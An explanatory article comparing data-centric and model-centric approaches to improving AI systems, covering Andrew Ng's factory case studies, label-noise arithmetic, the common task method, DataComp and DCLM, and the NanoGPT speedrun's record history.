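# Data-centric versus model-centric AI: improving the training data while the model stays fixed

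## What it means to hold the model or the data fixed

Data-centric AI is the practice of improving a machine-learning system by changing its training data while keeping the model and training procedure the same. In model-centric AI, researchers keep the data the same and change the model or the way they train it. Both terms became common through a campaign that the computer scientist Andrew Ng began in 2021. His letter *Data-Centric AI Development, Part 2* (2021) gives the formula "AI systems = Code + Data".

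### The parts of a training run

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, and training means finding good values for them. A computer runs an example through the model, compares the output with the right answer, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this with more examples and may go through the whole collection many times. For a model that sorts photographs, the examples are pictures with labels such as "cat" or "dog". For a language model, they are stretches of text, and the right answer is the piece of text that comes next.

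That piece is a token, which can be a whole word, a single character or a fragment of a word. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, a model that works with fragments might split "taller" into "tall" and "er". Developers measure text in tokens, and language-model datasets contain billions or trillions of them.

A model learns from its training set. Developers keep two other sets separate from it. They use the validation set to check each version as they work, and the test set only at the end. A model can memorize its training examples, so its score on them is a poor guide to how it will do on new ones. Validation scores have a weaker form of this problem, because a developer who uses them to pick the best of fifty versions has partly fitted the choice to the validation set. For these reasons Google treats the test result as the less biased measure, and ideally no example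 appears in more than one of the three sets. In data-centric work, "changing the data" means changing the training set. The test set has to stay the same so that scores remain comparable.

Everything else about the run is the training recipe, including the architecture (how the model's computations fit together), the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into changes to the parameters), the learning rate (how large each change is) and the schedule by which the learning rate rises and falls. "Fixed" can be meant strictly. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) sets up a competition in which contestants build training sets of captioned images, and its rules forbid changing the architecture, the optimizer, the number of training steps, the compute budget or any other training detail.

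The compute budget is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, that the training run may use. For language models there is a handy estimate:

FLOPs = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model sees, with repeats counted each time. The 6 is a convention: roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction for a token, and four more to work out the corrections. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, use this formula for a language-model competition, usually called DCLM. One of its settings has 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion tokens, which gives about 5.7 × 10²¹ operations, or some 3,700 hours on a single H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia. The smallest setting needs 26 hours.

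### A grid of recipes and datasets

Model-centric work holds the training set fixed and compares the test scores of models trained on it with different recipes. Data-centric work holds the recipe fixed and compares the scores it produces on different training sets. The test set and compute budget stay the same in both cases. The slides for MIT's lecture *Data-Centric AI vs Model-Centric AI* describe the model-centric task as producing the best model for a given dataset, and the data-centric task as improving the training dataset for any given model.

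Changing the model and the data at once is fine for someone who only wants the best possible system, but then it is hard to tell which change helped. The machine-learning author Raschka makes this point about research in general in *What is data-centric AI*, and Li and colleagues found the problem throughout the literature on language-model data. Researchers there mostly use the same tests, but they train with different architectures, hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate) or amounts of compute. If training set A beats training set B, A may be the better dataset, or it may have been used with a better learning-rate schedule.

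Xu, Escalera and colleagues (2021) call the data-centric format a "transposed" benchmark in *Codabench*, a paper about a platform for hosting competitions. In a classic benchmark, organizers supply datasets and participants submit algorithms. A transposed benchmark reverses these roles, with participants submitting datasets for the organizers' algorithms. Codabench's leaderboard has a column for each dataset or algorithm the organizers supply and a row for each submission, so swapping the roles transposes the table. The platform did not yet support leaderboards that could gain both rows and columns.

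A benchmark can have a data-centric format but serve a model-centric purpose. In the COMETH benchmark, participants submit a dataset and the platform runs a collection of existing methods on it, each of which estimates the mix of cell types in a tumour. Xu and colleagues count this as a step towards data-centric AI. But a clinician who uses it wants to know which method suits the data at hand, and finding out means comparing methods on a fixed dataset.

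Now take an invented example, with scores out of 100 on some test:

| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| **Old recipe** | 60 | 68 |
| **New recipe** | 64 | 72 if the gains add, 66 if they interact |

The old recipe on the old data scores 60, the baseline for measuring gains. Changing only the recipe raises the score to 64, while changing only the data raises it to 68. A model-centric team would report a gain of 4 points and a data-centric team a gain of 8. Nobody has yet trained the new recipe on the new data.

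If the gains add, that last cell is 60 + 4 + 8 = 72. The new data then improves the score by 8 points with either recipe, and the new recipe improves it by 4 points on either dataset. The two teams could work independently and combine their results at the end.

Suppose instead that the cell comes out at 66. The effect of each change then depends on the other, which statisticians call an interaction. The new data still adds 8 points with the old recipe but only 2 with the new one. The new recipe, which gained 4 points on the old data, loses 2 on the new data, so the old recipe is the better choice for anyone who has the new data. This could happen simply because the new recipe handles mislabelled examples well but is slightly less accurate on clean ones, and the new data contains few mislabelled examples.

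The interaction is the score with both changes, minus the scores with each change alone, plus the baseline score. Here that is 66 − 64 − 68 + 60 = −6, and in the additive case it is 0. It can also be positive, since a larger model may need a richer dataset before its size helps. Both changes together might then reach 78, for an interaction of +6.

Much of the later argument about data-centric AI depends on which of these cases holds. In the grid with 66, a competition that judges datasets with one fixed model picks the right dataset for users of either recipe, because the new data beats the old in both rows, though by less with the new recipe. If that cell were 62, the new data would help the old recipe and hurt the new one, and a competition that used the old recipe would pick the wrong dataset for everyone using the new one.

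The corner cell also affects how credit for the progress is divided. When it is 72, the total gain is 12 points, 8 from the data and 4 from the recipe, whichever came first. When it is 66, the gain is only 6 points, and the split depends on the order. Adopting the recipe first gives it 4 points and the data 2, while adopting the data first gives it 8 and the recipe minus 2. Averaging the two orders gives the data 5 points and the recipe 1, but this is only one possible convention.

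Some interaction between model and data improvements is an artefact of the units used to measure performance. If a training recipe and a dataset each raise a score from 90 to 96 on a test with a maximum of 100, combining them cannot give 102, even if the two improvements are independent.

To find out which case holds, somebody has to fill in the fourth cell, and each cell requires a complete training run. At DCLM's largest setting, a run takes 7,300 H100-hours, so a single row of ten datasets would take 73,000. This is a practical reason why most projects fill in only a strip of the grid, though Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on a full grid of seven recipes by seven datasets. Scores can also vary slightly between runs of the same recipe on the same data if the runs start from different random numbers. Mazumder, Banbury and colleagues (2022),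 in *DataPerf*, a suite of data competitions, averaged the baseline scores for their speech task over ten such random starts. A gap of 2 points, like the one in the example, might disappear if the runs were repeated in this way.

### Better data and more data

The grid does not specify what may differ between two columns, and definitions in the literature differ on this. Jakubik, Vössing and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Centric Artificial Intelligence*, separate refinement from extension. Refinement ("better data") works on existing examples by correcting labels, removing faulty examples, and increasing the share of rare but important cases. Extension ("more data") adds new examples, new measurements of existing ones (from an extra sensor, say), or labels for unlabeled examples. They count both as data-centric, provided someone chooses the additions to fill a gap, and contrast this with the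 "big data" habit of assuming that more is always better.

The MIT slides define data-centric AI more narrowly. They exclude doubling a dataset and retraining on it, as well as hand-picking a few examples expected to help. They reserve the term for systematic methods, such as an algorithm that selects a small subset to stand in for the whole. The objection to hand-picking seems to be about good engineering and doesn't affect the grid, since a hand-picked dataset is still a column. Doubling is a more serious problem because more data usually brings more compute. If the recipe prescribes ten passes over the training set, twice the data means twice the operations. The experimenter has then changed both the dataset and the compute budget, and a higher score may come from the extra training alone.

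Gadre and colleagues keep compute equal by fixing the number of examples the model sees, which is 12.8 billion at their largest setting. A contestant who submits 6.4 billion image-caption pairs gets two passes over them, and one who submits 3.2 billion gets four. Contestants can therefore choose a larger, more varied dataset or a smaller, more selective one without changing the amount of compute. A model trained on Gadre and colleagues' own filtered set of 1.4 billion pairs reached 79.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of recognizing objects in photographs. The same architecture, trained with the same compute on LAION-2B, an earlier public dataset of 2.3 billion pairs, reached 73.1%. The smaller set's advantage might not hold at a much larger budget, because the model would go over it many more times and repetition presumably stops helping at some point.

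Other organizers have fixed different things. Ng's 2021 contest, as Mazumder and colleagues describe it, capped the size of the submitted dataset, so each added example left less room for others.

Once the recipe and the budget are fixed, individual techniques are fairly easy to sort. A technique counts as data work if it produces a different training set that works with unchanged training code. Filtering out poor documents, removing duplicates, correcting labels and mixing several sources all count. So does adding synthetic text, which a language model writes from scratch or rewrites from existing pages. Repeating some examples to give them more weight also counts. The rules of DataComp, for example, allow a contestant to list the same image-caption pair more than once.

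Augmentation, which adds altered copies of examples, such as rotated or blurred photographs, can be data-centric or model-centric. It is data-centric if someone makes the copies in advance and stores them in the dataset. Many training programs instead alter the examples during training, which makes augmentation part of the training procedure. Curriculum learning, which presents easy examples before hard ones, appears on MIT's list of data-centric methods, but it has no effect if the fixed code shuffles the examples. A training procedure that tolerates wrong labels is model-centric, even though it was invented to deal with bad data.

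The budget's 6ND formula covers only the run that produces the scored model. This matters particularly for filtering and synthetic text, because the formula leaves out the compute used when a contestant has a language model grade billions of documents or write new ones. Li and colleagues limit this compute indirectly through the size of the candidate pool, the raw collection from which contestants select. Each setting of DCLM has its own pool, and they keep the pools small enough to favour methods that would work at larger sizes.

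Some writers use "data-centric" far more broadly than this. In their survey *Data-centric Artificial Intelligence*, Zha, Bhat and colleagues (2023) include the upkeep of databases and the data that a finished model receives, such as the wording of prompts. They also warn against confusing the term with "data-driven", which means only that data guides development and so also describes most model-centric work.

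Most teams that build AI systems for practical use do both data-centric and model-centric work. Zha and colleagues note that in production the data and the model tend to change in turn. Improving the data also requires a trained model, because the model's mistakes are the best guide to which examples are wrong or missing. Raschka recommends starting with a simple model, then improving the dataset, and only then carefully tuning the model, because good data will benefit every model one tries later. That advice is safest when the gains from better data and a better recipe add. In the interacting version of the invented grid, the new data still helps both recipes, but a team that switched recipes before the data improved would now score 2 points lower than if it had kept the old one.

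## The case for improving the data

Andrew Ng aimed his argument for data work at projects in which a factory or hospital wants an AI system for a narrow task of its own and has at most a few thousand examples. He launched his campaign on 24 March 2021 with a livestreamed talk, *A Chat with Andrew on MLOps* (machine learning operations, the work of building and running such systems reliably). He repeated the case that year in letters, at conferences and through a contest to improve a set of handwritten Roman numerals. Ng has both relevant experience and a commercial interest in the argument, since he founded Landing AI, which sells inspection software to manufacturers.

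### Ng's argument

The argument starts from the success of model-centric research, which over thirty years has produced neural networks whose code anyone can download. In *The Data-Centric AI Approach With Andrew Ng*, Ng (2021) calls that code "basically a solved problem" for many practical applications, though he adds that this was much less true four or five years earlier. "Solved" here means that there is little left to gain from improving the code. A steel plant that designs its own architecture, for example, will probably end up with something no better than the free one.

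Such a plant has little data, and nobody else can supply more. At an event covered by Fortune (2021), Ng pointed out that there is no collection of a million pictures of scratched smartphones. Every factory makes something different, so each may need a model trained on its own pictures. Ng told MIT Sloan that tens of thousands of projects worth $1 million to $5 million each were going undone because nobody could carry them out, and that he could not hire 10,000 engineers to build 10,000 custom systems. Data work is part of his answer because a plant's own staff can learn to label defects consistently, while few of them could design a neural network.

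Noise also does more harm in small datasets. At large internet companies, Ng could train on a hundred million noisy images and let the errors average out, but that fails with 50 or 100 images. In *Data-Centric AI Development, Part 2*, he says data work helps most with fewer than about 10,000 examples. He suggests checking whether the definition of the right answer is unambiguous, whether the examples cover the important cases, and whether the data keeps up with what the system encounters in use. If a dataset fails one of these checks, a better model mostly learns the flaws in the data.

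His last premise is that teams neglect this work. Academic benchmarks hold the data fixed, so researchers get their practice and credit from improving code. The best evidence of neglect comes from *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), for which Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues at Google Research interviewed 53 people who build AI for uses where mistakes can hurt someone, such as cancer diagnosis or landslide detection. Of these, 23 worked in or on India, 16 in or on the United States, and 14 in or on Nigeria, Kenya, Uganda or Ghana.

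The researchers studied "data cascades", meaning data problems that compound and do damage later in a project. Of the interviewees, 92% had experienced at least one, and 45.3% two or more in a given project. One eye-disease detector was trained on spotless images and failed in use when specks of dust got onto the pictures. A team in India that predicted where poachers would strike learned from the patrollers that its data was missing most past attacks. Some cascades went unnoticed for two or three years.

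Interviewees attributed the neglect of data to incentives. Work on models leads to publications, citations and jobs, while care for data is hard to track and rarely rewarded. Clients and funders were reluctant to pay for good data collection and labelling. University courses use small, clean datasets, but 74% of the interviewees had to collect data from scratch, and many said they were unprepared for it.

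This evidence supports the premise about neglect better than it supports Ng's conclusion. The interviewees described their own experience, the researchers recruited them partly through professional networks and personal contacts, and the questions concerned data quality, so data problems were bound to come up. The study has no comparable count of projects that failed because of a poor choice of model. It does suggest that ignorance is not the cause of the neglect, since most interviewees knew that data quality was important. Ng's audience knew it too. When he asked viewers during the March talk how to fix a struggling steel-inspection system, about 80% of roughly 2,000 voters chose improving the data over improving the code, as Hamid (2023) recounts in *Data-Centric and Model-Centric AI*.

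Ng concludes that the next week of work is better spent on the data than on the model when a good model is freely available, the dataset is small, and nobody has checked the labels carefully. He says this holds for many applications, but not all.

### Three factory projects

In the March talk Ng showed results from three inspection projects. The gains are in percentage points of accuracy over the baseline.

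| Task | Baseline | Gain from model work | Gain from data work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects in steel sheets | 76.2% | 0 | 16.9 |
| Defects in solar panels | 75.68% | 0.04 | 3.06 |
| Surface inspection | 85.05% | 0.00 | 0.4 |

The best-known example is the steel project, in which a plant wanted to recognize 39 types of defect with 90% accuracy. According to Ng, several teams spent months adjusting the model, searching over hyperparameters and trying other architectures, without success. One of his engineers then worked on the data with the plant's staff for about two weeks and raised accuracy above 90%. These figures have been widely repeated, including by Dovidavicius (2022) in *Data-Centric AI*.

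Landing AI's customer case study, *LandingLens Deep-Learning Software Cracks Complex Steel Inspection Code* (2021), describes the same project with some differences. The old system, years in development, had an accuracy of 70% to 80%, below that of the plant's human inspectors. The company's engineer and a handful of local workers then built "a new deep-learning model" that reached 93%, spending less than 10% of their time on model iterations. The model was therefore not strictly fixed, and some of the 16.9-point gain may come from the new model, though probably not much if months of earlier model work had produced nothing.

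Ng's favourite detail from this project is the foreign-particle defect, loosely a speck of lubricant on the steel. Two labellers drew rectangles around these specks differently. Both ways were reasonable, but the inconsistency made the defect harder for the algorithm to learn, and no other team had noticed it. Once Ng's engineer asked the second labeller to follow the first one's convention, the plant resolved the issue in two days.

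That anecdote alone cannot explain the headline gain. Only about 30 of the plant's roughly 10,000 images (0.3%) showed this defect. Even if the accuracy figure weighted all 39 types equally, perfecting one type could add at most 100/39, or about 2.6 points. The engineer must have found similar problems in many other types or changed something else.

The other two rows of the table are quoted less often and make the case less striking. The three-point gain on solar panels is useful, but the 0.4-point gain on surface inspection would be four images in a test set of 1,000. Ng has not disclosed the size of any of the test sets, the hours each side worked, or how many other projects Landing AI could have shown.

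It is also unclear whether anyone corrected the test labels. If two labellers disagreed about the training images, they presumably disagreed about the test images too (even the most widely used test sets contain label errors). A model that perfectly follows one labeller's convention would then lose points wherever the test label follows the other's. Correcting the test labels would raise the score without any change to the model or its training data.

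The steel project shows that inconsistent data can hold a system back for months while capable people tune the model, but not how often this happens. Hamid objects to the wider campaign for data-centric AI on these grounds, arguing that isolated successes do not prove one approach superior and that no study could feasibly compare the two in every application.

### Making labels consistent

Label noise, meaning wrong or inconsistent labels, is the data problem Ng talks about most. Much of it comes from careful people who read vague instructions differently. If labellers are asked to draw boxes around the iguanas in a photograph, one may draw a box around each animal, another may extend a box to include a long tail that runs behind the next iguana, and a third may draw one big box around all of them. If they are asked to transcribe a voice query that begins with "um", some will write down the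 "um" and others will leave it out.

Ng's ideal is a deterministic rule that connects input to label, and his standard example is a scratched pill. If the labels switch back and forth between "OK" and "defect" when the photographs are sorted by scratch length, the labellers have no common rule. The remedy is to choose a length, say 2.5 millimetres, above which a scratch counts as a defect, and relabel the photographs accordingly. In the example in Ng's slides, *The Data-centric AI Approach*, the four pills with the shortest scratches end up labelled OK and the four with the longest end up labelled defective.

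To find such problems without relying on an engineer to notice them by chance, Ng has two or more people independently label the same sample of images. Many projects do this and take the majority vote, but he treats disagreements as a sign that the labelling instructions need work. The labellers settle each ambiguous case together and add the decision to the instructions, with pictures of typical examples, borderline cases and near misses. Manufacturers call this document a defect book. At the steel plant, it let locally hired temporary workers do much of the labelling, while the plant's experts reviewed their work.

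Ng advises that almost any standard is better than none. That is right for training the algorithm, but choosing the 2.5-millimetre rule also redefines the objective, as Ng himself notes. The new task is more clearly defined, and part of the model's higher score may come from the task being easier. A pharmaceutical company that cares about whether scratches let in moisture would want to know that the length rule predicts this before relying on the score.

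### The error-analysis loop

Relabelling everything is expensive, so Ng decides where to look by studying the model's mistakes. The procedure runs as follows.

1. Train a model on the data as it stands.
2. Sort its errors on the validation set by type of case, and pick a type where it does badly and where improvement would count.
3. Find out why. Have several people label a sample of those cases and see whether they agree.
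4. Fix that part of the data. If the labellers disagree, rewrite the definition and relabel. If the photographs are blurred or have poor contrast, discard them or refocus the camera. If there are too few examples, collect more, or make some by augmentation or synthesis.
5. Retrain and go back to step 2.

In a hypothetical validation set of 1,000 pills, a model misclassifies 12 of 600 unblemished pills, 10 of 250 chipped ones and 45 of 150 scratched ones, for an accuracy of 93.3%. Eliminating every error on chipped pills would raise accuracy by 1 percentage point, while halving the errors on scratched pills would raise it by more than 2. With a 30% error rate on scratched pills, the scratch data also has a good chance of containing a simple problem. If a team bought 1,000 more random photographs instead of improving the scratch data, most would show unblemished pills, which the model already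 classifies well.

Ng sees a main advantage of data work in letting a team improve one slice of the problem, whereas swapping the architecture changes performance everywhere in ways that are hard to steer. In an example from his talk, reported by the data-labelling company iMerit, a team whose speech recognizer struggles with car noise can collect more clips recorded in cars or make the transcripts of noisy clips more consistent. He proposes the same method when an audit shows that a loan model serves a minority group badly, but warns that it is no panacea.

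Data repairs continue after the system goes into use, because products and cameras change. Checking many rounds of repairs against one validation set carries the usual risk of overfitting, because the training data itself comes to partly fit those images.

### What a wrong label costs

Ng's theoretical argument for clean labels is that they let a model's error fall faster as the training set grows. If a deterministic rule connects inputs to labels, the error can fall in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. If there is no such rule, theory guarantees only a fall in proportion to 1/√m in the worst case. At that rate, cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as much data instead of 10 times. Ng says that with clean and consistent labels he gets surprisingly good models from 50 images of a defect.

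A small calculation gives a feeling for the sizes involved. Suppose every image has a true label, "defect" or "fine", and that a tired labeller writes down the opposite one with probability p, whatever the image shows. At p = 0.12, about 60 labels in a set of 500 are wrong. Suppose also that 60% of long scratches are truly defects, against 40% of short ones, and the algorithm has to discover that 20-point difference. In the noisy labels, the share of defects among long scratches is

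0.88 × 60% + 0.12 × 40% = 57.6%

and among short ones it is 42.4%. The difference is now 15.2 points, which is 0.76 times the true one. In general the flips shrink it by a factor of 1 − 2p. Random error in a measured share falls with the square root of the number of images, so seeing a difference 0.76 times as large with the same confidence takes 1/0.76², or 1.73, times as many images. Therefore

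n noisy labels ≈ n × (1 − 2p)² clean labels

and 500 labels at 12% noise are worth about 289 clean ones. Correcting the 60 wrong labels restores the other 211.

In the March talk, Ng offered the rule of thumb that with 500 examples, 12% of them noisy, cleaning up the noise is about as effective as collecting another 500 examples. By the formula, a team would need 866 noisy examples to match 500 clean ones, which means collecting 366 more. His rule is therefore roughly right but slightly overstates the benefit of cleaning. Dovidavicius makes a stronger claim, that better labels are worth three times the data. By the formula, that is true only if about 21% of the labels are wrong.

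Whether cleaning takes less work than collecting new examples depends on how easily the errors can be found. Rechecking all 500 labels to find 60 bad ones takes more labelling than the 366 new examples would have needed. Cleaning takes less work when examples are rare. At the steel plant, foreign particles showed up in about 30 images per 10,000, so doubling their number would have meant gathering about 10,000 more images, while redrawing the rectangles on 30 images takes a morning.

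The formula is an approximation that works best when the true answer is uncertain, as with the 60% and 40% above. If 95% of long scratches and 5% of short ones are defects, a few clean labels make the pattern obvious, while noisy labels still vary a good deal. An exact calculation shows that 500 noisy labels are then worth only about 103 clean ones. The formula therefore understates the value of cleaning on clear-cut tasks like this one, which are the kind Ng recommends creating.

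The calculation also assumes that mistakes are random. If one labeller always calls short scratches defects, every additional label from that person repeats the mistake. With 39 types of defect instead of two, errors scattered evenly over the other 38 do less harm than the formula implies, because no single wrong answer gets many labels. But labellers usually confuse particular pairs, such as chips and scratches, which makes the problem a two-way choice again. The calculation also assumes a learner that averages over examples, while deep networks can memorize even random labels, according to MIT's course slides.

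New examples can also cover conditions that the existing set misses, such as different lighting or a new batch of material. Cleaning the existing labels, even perfectly, will not fill those gaps.

### More data and better data

The idea that data beats algorithms is much older than Ng's campaign. A well-known demonstration is *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001), by Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft Research. The task was to choose the right word from a set that writers often confuse, such as "then" and "than". Banko and Brill trained four learning methods on up to a billion words, about a thousand times more than anyone had used for this problem. They did not have to label the text by hand, because in well-edited text the word on the page is the right answer. All four methods were still improving at a billion words, and Banko and Brill suggested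 that the field reconsider how it divided money between algorithms and larger collections of text.

Google researchers Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira generalized this in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), arguing that simple models with a lot of data do better than elaborate models with less. One of their examples was a set of word-sequence counts from a trillion words of web text. The text was full of spelling mistakes and broken sentences, but it was a million times larger than the Brown Corpus, a carefully prepared collection from the 1960s, and they judged that its size outweighed these flaws.

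Ng agrees with them that many teams overrate algorithms, but he differs on the remedy, and one of his tips is that more data is not always better. They disagree mostly because they have different circumstances in mind. By the formula above, a trillion words at 12% noise are still worth 578 billion clean ones, and a company that wants more can crawl more of the web. A factory with 500 photographs loses the same fraction, but the loss matters more because its model is on the steep part of the learning curve and more photographs may not exist.

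### Where the gains stop

The most serious objection to the factory cases is that holding the model fixed makes data work look better than it is if earlier tuning has already brought the model close to its limit. Both kinds of work have diminishing returns, and at the steel plant, people had worked on the model for months while nobody had looked hard at the labels. Companies that hire an outside firm have usually got stuck already, so such cases are more common among a consultant's projects than in general. Ng could reply that he assumes downloaded networks start out near their limit, which would put most practical projects in the plant's position from the first day. The steel figures fit that claim, but they fit equally well with the narrower claim that data work helps more after months of model tuning.

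A weak fixed model can also make data work look more effective than it is. *Enhancing the Performance of Computer Vision Systems in Industry* (Nieberl, Zeiser and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on photographs of cast metal parts. The model-centric approach, tuning the settings of a small network with two convolutional layers (the layers that pick out visual features), reached 83%. With the network and settings then fixed, removing 39 badly labelled images raised the result to 86%, balancing the classes with flipped and resized copies raised it to 89%, and adding 59 synthetic pictures of defects raised it to 93%.

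The total gain looks real, since missed defects fell from 20 to 7. But the test set had 123 images, so each step of three or four points reflects just a few of them. On a second dataset, of leather, accuracy on 60 test images went from 53% to 27% and then to 62%. The model got the initial 53% by classifying every image as good. These swings are too erratic to support either approach.

Nieberl and colleagues also cite earlier work on the casting data that started from large networks pretrained on other images, retrained only the last layers, and reached 99.72%. That team may have used a different version or split of the dataset, so the scores are not strictly comparable. Still, starting from a good pretrained model would probably have beaten all the data work combined. Ng's advice assumes that a team has already done this, and his argument has little force otherwise.

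Gains from improving the data also diminish. Cleaning a dataset with a fraction p of wrong labels can multiply its effective size by at most 1/(1 − 2p)², which is 1.73 at 12% noise, 1.23 at 5% and 1.04 at 1%. Each error also takes longer to find as the labels improve, because a reviewer finds a wrong label about once in every 8 images at 12% noise but once in 100 at 1%. Collecting more data has no such ceiling, but where the error falls as 1/√m, halving it takes four times as many examples, and halving it again takes sixteen times the original number. The surface-inspection project may have gained just 0.4 points because its labels were already mostly correct.

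Once the data has been cleaned, it is worth trying to improve the model again, even if earlier work on it gained nothing. Inconsistent labels can hide the difference between a good model and a better one, because both lose accuracy to the same contradictions. Ng's steel figures fill three cells of the earlier grid: 76.2% for the old model on the old data, 76.2% for improved models on the old data, and 93.1% for roughly the old model on the cleaned data. The cell for improved models on the cleaned data is empty, so nobody knows whether the months of model work would have raised accuracy once the labels were consistent.

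## The case for improving the model on fixed data

Researchers began to hold datasets fixed because it had been hard to show that work in AI was making progress. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Laboratories, published a letter attacking speech recognition research. He likened the researchers to "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". He complained that each built an elaborate system that did very little or failed in some obscure way, and that nobody learned anything the next person could build on. He called the work "an experience, not an experiment". Liberman (2010) recounts in *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary of an IBM speech researcher, that Pierce's letter stopped most speech recognition research in the United States.

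### The common task method

Jelinek joined IBM in 1972, and his group got around Pierce's objection by comparing algorithms on the same training and test sets, using an automatically calculated score. In 1986 Charles Wayne adopted the idea for a new speech programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, and made research groups compete in this way. Liberman calls this the common task method. In its full form, a referee keeps the test set hidden, runs every submission on it and reports the score.

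When all competitors use the same data, a difference between two scores comes from their recipes, or from chance or unequal compute. Even a 1% gain is worth having, because anyone with the data can reproduce it and add further gains. Liberman says that many such small improvements, without any major breakthrough, had made speech recognition and machine translation quite workable by 2010. This approach also let newcomers enter the field cheaply and gave funders evidence of steady progress, though many researchers complained at first that the constant testing felt like kindergarten.

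This history has no control group, and over the same decades computers became much faster and collections of speech and text grew larger. The method also has a built-in limit, because error rates on a common task tend to fall by a fixed percentage each year towards a floor that depends partly on the quality of the data.

The standard version of ImageNet, the best-known shared benchmark in computer vision, has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories and 50,000 validation photographs. Most researchers report validation accuracy because the organizers never published the test labels. AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, scores 56.5% on the validation photographs, and the best model of 2018 scores 82.9%. Researchers gained those 26 points without new training photographs, but they also used far more compute, so better methods explain only part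 of the gain.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, which the researcher Keller Jordan started in 2024, is a current contest with fixed data. Contestants write code that trains a small language model as quickly as possible on one machine with eight H100 chips. The model must match the quality that Andrej Karpathy reached in 45 minutes when he reproduced the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

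Jordan (2024), in *Modded-NanoGPT*, requires contestants to leave the training and validation token streams unchanged. Both come from FineWeb, a public collection of web text. The model must reach an average loss of 3.28 or less on the first 10,485,760 validation tokens, and contestants must repeat the run often enough to show this at a significance level of p < 0.01. Jordan also bans some compiler settings that save seconds but add half an hour of preparation. Contestants may change everything else, including the architecture, the optimizer and the low-level code.

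The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave the token that came next. A loss of 3.28 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−3.28), or about 3.8%, for the correct token out of roughly 50,000. DataComp compares the scores reached with a fixed amount of compute, while the speedrun compares the time taken to reach a fixed score.

| Date | Record | Main change |
|---|---|---|
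| May 2024 | 45 minutes | Karpathy's baseline |
| October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | Muon, a new optimizer |
| November 2024 | 5.03 minutes | Faster attention code, longer context |
| January 2025 | 2.93 minutes | Smaller batches |
| March 2026 | 1.43 minutes | Dozens of small changes |
| By October 2026 | 39.9 seconds | Several changes to model, optimizer and code |
| 28 October 2026 | 6.7 seconds | Hints from a table of earlier text |

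The contest's most influential product is the optimizer Muon. With an ordinary optimizer, a few strong directions can dominate each update to a matrix of parameters. Muon rescales the update so that every direction gets roughly equal weight. Jordan estimates that it needs about two-thirds as much text to reach the same loss and adds less than 2% to the running time. Moonshot AI later used it to train Kimi K2, a far larger model.

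Most of the speed-up came from existing ideas. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, classified the 77 records set by March 2026, which together made training 31 times faster. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing ideas 3.0, and inventions 1.6. One record cut the time by 30% essentially by switching to a newly released library. *Progress over Points* (2025), which proposes the speedrun as a model for future benchmarks, argues that a new best time strongly implies an innovation in language modelling. METR's figures make that hard to accept as a general rule, since a faster memory-access pattern can also set a record.

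Measuring small gains precisely is still useful. *Aster* (2026) describes an AI system that took 1.6 seconds off a record of 96.8 seconds by rewriting low-level code. Nobody could have detected so small an effect if each contestant had used different training text. Another AI system, Station, found that one of the compiled code's settings had had no effect for months.

The fixed format also makes the speedrun easy to grade automatically. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) uses the speedrun as a training task for AI agents, and the grader fails any script that alters the validation tokens. Another version of the speedrun counts training steps instead of seconds. Prime Intellect, an AI company, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cut that version's baseline from 3,290 steps to 2,726 in about nine days of agent time. The human record is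 2,600 steps.

It is hard to say what "fixed data" means. In January 2025, when the official record was 2.99 minutes, a contestant reached 2.77 with a different tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The new tokenizer needed a vocabulary only about half as large, which made the model smaller. Jordan listed the run as interesting but outside the rules, because the tokens had changed.

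The second case is the 6.7-second run. Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, used the machine's idle processors to build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. Karpathy's baseline trained on 10 billion tokens, and Brunborg's model trains on only a small part of the text in the table. The largest single improvement since January 2025 therefore came from giving the model access to more text, although the contest was meant to hold the text fixed. The method needs new training code, so it is not data-centric work in the usual sense.

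The hints also change what the target loss means. On passages from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice* in the validation text, a model without hints has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, while Brunborg's has a loss of 0.03 to 0.19. He attributes most of the overall gain to ordinary phrases, but low loss on either kind of text lowers the average in the same way. A model with almost no loss on repeated text can therefore reach the target of 3.28 while predicting new text worse than Karpathy's model did.

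### Model research and larger training runs

Almost all language models trained today use the Transformer, an architecture from 2017. Earlier recurrent networks read a text one token at a time, and each step depended on the previous one. During training, a Transformer processes all the positions in a text at once, so many chips can share the work. In image networks, adding layers beyond a couple of dozen used to make results worse even on the training photographs, a problem that cleaner photographs would not have fixed. Residual connections, introduced in 2015, made deeper networks trainable by letting each layer pass its input along and add only a correction.

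The case for model research rests heavily on advances like these, which make larger training runs possible. A test at one small budget can miss their value. Suppose an old and a new recipe have these losses when trained with C units of compute, with lower being better:

old recipe: loss = 4.00 / C^0.05

new recipe: loss = 4.10 / C^0.07

In an example with invented numbers, the old recipe scores 4.00 at C = 1 and the new one 4.10, where lower is better. The new recipe needs 42% more compute to catch up, so a speedrun at that size would lead researchers to reject it. The curves cross at about C = 3.4, and at C = 1,000 the new recipe scores 2.53 and the old one 2.83. The old recipe would then need almost ten times the compute to match the new one. METR cites a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues that found the largest efficiency gains in innovations whose benefits grow with scale, including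 the Transformer.

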